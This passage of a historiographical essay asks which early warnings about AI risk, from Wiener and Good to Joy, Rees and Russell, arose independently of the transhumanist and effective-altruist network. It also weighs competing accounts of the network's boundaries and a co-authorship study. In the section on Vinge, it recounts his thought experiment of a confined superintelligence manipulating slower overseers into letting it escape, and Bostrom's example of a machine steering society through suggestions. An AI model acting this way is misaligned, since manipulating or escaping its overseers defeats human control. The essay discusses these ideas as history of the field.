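Gleiberman could reply that the plan belonged to the Oxford group, which merely found GiveWell useful. Ord's job at Bostrom's institute would fit that account, but the pledge he designed fits it less well. In 2011 its wording still committed members to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries, and someone who wanted money for AI research would be unlikely to ask people to promise it to another cause. Gleiberman might answer that the organisers wanted recruits more than donations.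 That is possible, but evidence that people shifted their focus from poverty to AI cannot establish it, because they would have done the same if they had sincerely changed their minds.

The leaders also didn't hide their interest in existential risk very carefully. Beckstead defended existential-risk charities under a post on GiveWell's own blog in 2010, where any donor could read him. Gleiberman herself says that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and she has no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. There is fairly good evidence for a more modest charge, that by about 2012 some leaders knew the public had a simpler picture of their aims than they did, and found this helpful for recruitment. That evidence is little help in judging what Ord intended in 2007.

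Her definition of the movement also affects her result. She defines effective altruism essentially as what its founders and the heads of its main organisations say it is, and she treats "grassroots" members who care mainly about poverty as marginal. This is sensible for a study of who controls the money, but it excludes most of the people unconnected with transhumanism from the movement's centre, which makes that centre look transhumanist.

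### One community or one mailing list

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) draw the line by how people produce knowledge. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares ways of deciding what is true. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and other activities.

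The word "merged" is useful because it allows for several beginnings. Groups that share standards of evidence today may have started separately, as GiveWell and the Singularity Institute did. But Ahmed and her colleagues describe a recent community, and their criterion does not date the merger or settle the four disputed cases. It also leaves the edge of the community uncertain, since an engineer may enter a safety competition for the prize money and ignore everything else the organisers believe.

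At the other extreme, Jon Evans's online essay series *Extropia's Children* (2022) traces the whole network to one source, the Extropians' mailing list of the 1990s. The archive supports this claim for the people who matter most to the history of AI risk, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

A history told this way starts with people who became famous and works back to a source they share. At least five of the roughly 2,000 people who wrote to the list became prominent in the network, but most of the others had no part in what followed. The network also had other sources. Singer's moral philosophy reached effective altruism without passing through the list, and Leslie's work on extinction reached Bostrom through books and academic contacts. Evans can reply that the list could still be the most important source. He may be right about the argument about runaway AI, but not about giving to the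 poor.

The accounts that go back far enough place the disputed cases as follows. Some entries are the authors' own statements, and others follow from their criteria.

| Account | Criterion | Start | Extropians | World Transhumanist Association | Bostrom's papers before 2005 | Oxford institute in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Torres | Shared concepts and methods | 2002 | Background | Background | The 2002 paper starts the field | In the transhumanist wave |
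| Gebru and Torres | Common ancestry and overlapping members | Late 1980s | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside, through Bostrom |
| Gleiberman | Continuity of leaders and aims | 1980s | Inside, as the origin | Inside, as a rebranding | Inside | Inside, as a rebranding |
| Evans | Descent from one mailing list | 1990s | Inside, as the source | Inside, through its founders | Inside, through Bostrom | Inside, through Bostrom and Sandberg |

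Three of the four accounts place every case inside the network, but their findings are not independent, because all three follow the careers of the same few men, especially Bostrom. The same criteria could give a different answer if applied to the ordinary members of the World Transhumanist Association or to the Oxford institute's first philosophers.

### Measuring the clusters

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), a large study of co-authorship by Dani Roytburg and Miller, seems to offer a way out of these disputes, since it requires no judgement about who influenced whom. It examines how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems.

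They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check whether each was relevant. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and one with only ethics keywords scored 0. They classed anything in between as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

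The co-authorship network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers and links those who wrote together. Of all the links, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same side. Among links involving a safety researcher, the share was 73.5 per cent, and among those involving an ethics researcher, it was 68.2 per cent.

The headline figure needs care because 51 per cent of authors in this network had a mixed record. The three percentages agree exactly if every link joins two people whom the researchers had assigned to safety or ethics. In that case, for every 100 links between safety researchers, there were about 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two groups, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, were within a group. The calculation therefore seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Including them as a separate group could make the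 divide look less sharp.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how safety and ethics researchers connect through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. This is good evidence of a real but moderate separation.

Their claim that the bridge between the fields is fragile is less convincing. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between the sides, and that share fell to zero when the researchers removed the top 100 people. With random labels, the share was 52.9 per cent and also fell to zero. Most of the fragility seems to arise because the whole network depends on its best-connected authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

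### Why present clusters cannot settle the past

Even a perfect map of these papers would not show who belonged to the network in 2000. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their data leave out the earlier work that shaped both communities. They say in their background section that AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and owes much to effective altruism, but they take this from the literature without testing it.

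They also sorted researchers by subject, so someone who studies how to make image classifiers more reliable can count as a safety researcher without any connection to effective altruism. Their keyword boundary is nominalist, meaning that they chose it to suit their own question, which was about two fields in the 2020s.

Above all, clusters change over time. A historian who saw only the ties between effective altruists and the Singularity Institute's staff in 2014 might assume that they had always been one group. A historian who mapped only present allies could make the opposite mistake with More and Yudkowsky, who now hold nearly opposite views about AI. The map could put them in different clusters and leave out the 1990s mailing list where they argued with each other and where both encountered the argument.

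Co-authorship data would have missed most of the important writing from that time. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* through his own institute, and Bostrom and Hanson argued by email in 1996. The nearest equivalent for 2000 would be a map of who replied to whom in the Extropians' archive, limited to threads about dangerous machines.

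## Which early warnings count as independent under each boundary

The boundaries place the four disputed cases as follows.

| Case | Label (from about 2009) | Organisational (from 2000) | Transhumanist (from 1988) | Influence (no start date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians | Outside | Outside until 2000, then inside | Inside | Inside, where the network used a subscriber's arguments |
| World Transhumanist Association | Outside | Outside until 2000, then inside | Inside | Partly inside, mainly through Bostrom's texts |
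| Bostrom's papers before 2005 | Outside | 1997 and 1998 outside, *Existential Risks* (2002) inside, 2003 open to dispute | Inside | Inside |
| Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 | Outside | Outside, unless a shared post comes to light | Inside, through Bostrom | Inside, through Bostrom's papers |

All four predate the network's names, so the label boundary excludes them. They also have Bostrom in common. The transhumanist boundary includes the Extropians and the association by definition, but it includes the papers and the Oxford institute only because of Bostrom.

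The cases differ mostly in the organisational column, because the Oxford institute shared neither a forum nor money with the Singularity Institute in the Oxford institute's first year. Contact also proves more in some cases than in others, since a reader of *Existential Risks* had certainly met the argument about AI, but someone who knew an Extropian might not have.

### How to score a warning

Six well-known people who warned about advanced AI show how much the choice of boundary affects a count. For each of them, the verdict depends on which came first, the concern or the contact:

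- *Yes*, they have an independent origin, if there is evidence of the concern from before they could have met, or did meet, anyone or anything inside the boundary.
- *No*, if there is evidence that the contact came first.
- *Unknown*, if the evidence does not settle the order.

A "no" means only that they had the chance to copy the idea, so a historian can't claim them as a separate origin.

### Wiener and Good

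Norbert Wiener gave his warning in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He described programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. Machines could therefore surpass their designers, and they often worked too fast for anyone to follow. He argued that if people cannot step in before a machine has finished, they need to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they "really desire".

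Wiener's examples are machines that do exactly what they are told. A bottle factory set to maximise production bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that has learned from war games wins the war on points and sacrifices the nation. These are closer to Bostrom's example of a machine given a mathematical problem than to a robot revolt, although he also took seriously Samuel Butler's Victorian prediction that machines would take control. *Extropy* first appeared 28 years later, so none of the disputed groups can have given Wiener the idea.

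I. J. Good's warning, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is much briefer. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

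Good mentions the danger only in that proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". A strict historian might therefore call Good the source of an argument that others turned into a warning.

Good's dates are secure under either boundary. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes his note tracing the paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963. His only documented contact with the disputed groups is the invitation to Hanson's debate in 1998.

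### Vinge

Vinge spoke at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. He expected people to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and listed human extinction among the possible results.

Vinge was partly answering Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that such machines would be dangerous, but thought people could use them safely by confining them or giving them rules. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and the prisoner would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that led to escape. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour people who built machines without them.

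None of the 30 sources in Vinge's list is an Extropian publication, but this is weak evidence of independence because *Extropy* had existed for five years and he could have read it without citing it. Vinge also cites a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, when he describes how recognition of the coming "cataclysm" spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. If that piece already contained the concern, as his description implies, it is stronger evidence, because he reached the concern before there were any organised transhumanists to learn from. A historian who counts only the 1993 paper has to mark his independence as unknown under the transhumanist boundary.

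Hanson records that Vinge joined the Extropians' list for the 1998 discussion of his own idea, but by then Vinge had probably been influencing the Extropians for years. Bostrom's 1996 example of a very fast machine that steers society through reasonable-sounding suggestions is similar enough to Vinge's prisoner to suggest that Bostrom had read Vinge.

### Joy and Rees

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traces his worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him there that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but he took it seriously this time because he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book.

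Joy's article, which *Wired* published in April 2000, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and wondered whether his own work was helping to build humanity's replacement. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

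Joy's article draws on Kurzweil, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humans, but it cites neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. Joy had spoken at the first conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute, in October 1989, and two of his 15 notes refer to the institute's conference or website. He also took the estimate that humanity runs at least a 30 per cent risk of extinction from John Leslie's *The End of the World*. Bostrom used the same book two years later, so he and Joy could make similar arguments without either having read the other.

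Joy counts as independent under the organisational boundary by three months, because the Singularity Institute was not founded until 27 July 2000. He does not count as independent under the transhumanist boundary, because Kurzweil appears on published lists of the Extropians' members and Moravec gave a paper to the association's journal. The lists don't include the date Kurzweil became a member, so someone who requires proof of membership in 1998 would have to mark Joy as unknown.

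Joy's account also shows that contact with earlier writers can prove little about their influence. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and it left him calm about the future. When he reread it in 1999, he was dismayed at how much of its long section on dangers he had forgotten. The passage that troubled him most in Kurzweil's book was about people drifting into dependence on machines. Joy then discovered that Kurzweil, a transhumanist, was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the anti-technology terrorist known as the Unabomber.

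Of the six warnings, the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century* (2003) is the least specific to AI. According to Bostrom (2009), Rees gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century, but AI was only one of the human-made dangers he had in mind. The headline of Turney's (2003) review was about a bored teenager destroying the planet.

Rees knew of both Joy and Kurzweil. Fourmilab (2003) complained in a review that he attached a label to almost everyone he named, calling Kurzweil a "guru" but describing Joy's career respectfully. Rees is therefore not independent under the transhumanist boundary if Kurzweil is inside it, though he plainly was not Kurzweil's disciple. The review doesn't mention Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but a single paragraph is weak evidence of what Rees had read. *Existential Risks* had been out for a year and the Singularity Institute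 had been publishing for longer, so it is unknown whether he counts as independent under the organisational boundary.

Joy and Rees may also have both drawn on the "concerned scientists" who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945, whom Beard and Torres treat as part of the prehistory of their field. Joy writes at length about the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and he wanted the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up his concerns alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. His model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. None of this came from the transhumanists, who mostly wanted the technologies Joy proposed to give up.

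### When Russell began to worry

Of the six, the computer scientist Stuart Russell is the hardest to place in time. His first documented contact with any of the disputed groups was in September 2013, when he was the keynote speaker at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference. Time's *Stuart Russell* dates the start of his preoccupation with the question "What if we succeed?" to about then, which is too imprecise to show whether it began before the invitation.

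Russell had certainly asked the question 19 years before the keynote. *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, an account of a lecture he gave in Cambridge, notes that he used it as the title of the last chapter of his 1994 textbook, and that he had been thinking about the subject for over 20 years.

However, the chapter title alone doesn't show that Russell was warning about AI, because an author can ask what would happen if AI researchers succeeded and conclude that everyone would be better off. If the chapter expressed real concern, Russell was independent of everything that began in 2000 or later, and only his contact with the Extropians before 1994 would remain unknown. If his concern began about 2013, the order of events is unknown under all three dated boundaries. The table uses the later date because that is when he became known for the concern.

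### The count

| Person | Date of concern | Label | Organisational | Transhumanist | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | 1965 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vinge | 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joy | 1998 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rees | 2003 | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
| Russell | about 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Independent | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

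The unknowns leave some room. If all of them turned out in favour of independence, the counts would be six, six, four and zero.

These six people are not a sample. They are here because their dates run from well before the first disputed group to well after the last, which makes differences between the boundaries easy to see. Other choices would give other totals. *Timeline of AI safety* lists several less famous warnings from before 1988:

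- In 1966 Cecil Maxwell predicted that nations would hand their decisions to machines to keep up with one another, and that this would end in a worldwide dictatorship.
- In a book of 1979, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how difficult it would be to align the goals of very intelligent machines with those of humans.
- In 1987 Mitchell Waldrop argued that such machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it.

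Adding these three would raise the counts under the dated boundaries to eight, seven and six out of nine, and the choice of boundary would seem to matter less. Replacing Wiener, Good and Vinge with three authors who, like Richard Posner, published in 2004 and whose reading is undocumented would make it seem to matter more. Five of the six would still be independent under the label boundary, but only one would be under the organisational boundary and none under the transhumanist boundary.

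People who are independent of the network are also not necessarily independent of one another. Vinge quotes Good, Vinge and Joy both draw on Moravec, and Rees had read or at least heard of Joy. The five people who count as independent under the label boundary therefore represent fewer than five separate origins. A historian who multiplied the odds once for each of them, as in the invented example of the six authors, would overstate the evidence.

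### Warnings from before 1988

Wiener and Good count as independent under every boundary that has a start date. Moving the start date earlier would not be enough to change this. Torres counts the biologist Julian Huxley as an early transhumanist, and Huxley was active when Wiener gave his lecture, but he did not belong to an organised transhumanist movement. An earlier date would also only make contact possible. It would not show that Wiener took his concern about machines from Huxley, and the predecessor Wiener names is Butler.

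Good's invitation to the 1998 debate came too late to affect what he wrote in the 1960s. The same reasoning applies to Vinge if his *Omni* piece expressed the concern. Only the influence boundary can include people who wrote so early, because the others depend on when the contact happened.

### Where the choice matters most

Only the verdicts on Joy and Rees depend on which of the three dated boundaries is used. They published in 2000 and 2003, after the Extropians had organised but before anyone used the network's present names. Before 1988, the network did not exist under any of the three boundaries, so nobody could have met a member. Between 1988 and the early 2010s, a person could have met a transhumanist or someone from the Singularity Institute without meeting anyone who called himself a rationalist or an effective altruist.

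Two people are weak evidence for a general rule, but Posner also fits it. He counts as independent under the label boundary, and his status under the others is unknown.

The organisational and label boundaries can still give different results after 2011. Russell's keynote connects him with an institute that was inside the organisational boundary but had never adopted the rationalist or effective-altruist label. If a document showed that his concern began with that visit, he would no longer count as independent under the organisational boundary but might still do so under the label boundary. Such cases became rarer after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

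### The circular boundary

The zero in the influence column follows from the definition of the network, not from historical evidence. If a historian defines the network as everyone who shares its concern about AI, then anyone who gives such a warning belongs to it. No warning could therefore come from outside, whatever the archives contained.

Defining membership by citation gives nearly the same result. In 2013 Jonah Sinick posted *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong and pointed out a "strong overlap" with the site's own discussions of AI. If being cited by the network is enough for membership, posts like this one made Wiener a member more than half a century after his lecture, even though he did not get the idea from the network.

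Applied strictly, the citation rule counts an author as independent if the network never cited them. Historians can find few such authors because the network has diligently catalogued earlier work, so an old warning tends to stop counting as independent at about the time people rediscover it. For example, a list of earlier work that MIRI published in 2013 included even Blay Whitby's little-known 1996 book on the ethics of AI.

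The influence boundary includes both people who used the network's ideas and people whose ideas the network used. A warning can be less independent only if the person giving it had already used the network's ideas. A historian could fix the boundary by counting only people who used those ideas, which would put Wiener, Good and Vinge outside again. But the historian would still have to decide who belongs to the network before identifying its ideas. Starting from the organised transhumanists would give these six people the same verdicts as in the transhumanist column.

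The original, wide version is useful for describing what later researchers inherited. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces fears of existential risk from AI back to Wiener, and the culture of today's safety researchers to cybernetics and transhumanism. Such a lineage can include Wiener because calling him an ancestor does not imply that he learned anything from those who came after him.

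### Russell's independent judgement

If Russell began to worry about AI only because Bostrom's colleagues persuaded him, which is the least favourable account, his warning would not count as independent under the organisational or transhumanist boundary. His opinion of the argument would still be worth having, because he was well placed to reject it. He was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written a textbook that, according to its website, more than 1,500 colleges and universities use. He owed neither his post nor his reputation to the network, and he had spent his career in the field the argument criticises.

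Russell's use of the argument also suggests that he examined it. Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world* describes his diagnosis in *Human Compatible*, his book on the control of AI. Researchers had borrowed their idea of intelligence from humans, and judged a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell, a leading teacher in the field, came to think that the entire field had made a dangerous mistake in doing so. On Barnett's test, someone who knew only that Russell had heard Bostrom's argument could not have predicted that he would find fault with the field's definition of intelligence.

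The diagnosis may owe something to Wiener. In 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe credited him with stating the problem clearly in 1960 and added that nobody had solved it. Russell also listened to people outside the network. In 2013 an email from Human Rights Watch led him to campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Stuart Russell's judgement is easiest to defend as independent before 2016, when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus that same year, and any money the centre took from such funders would make his later endorsements weaker evidence than his earlier ones.
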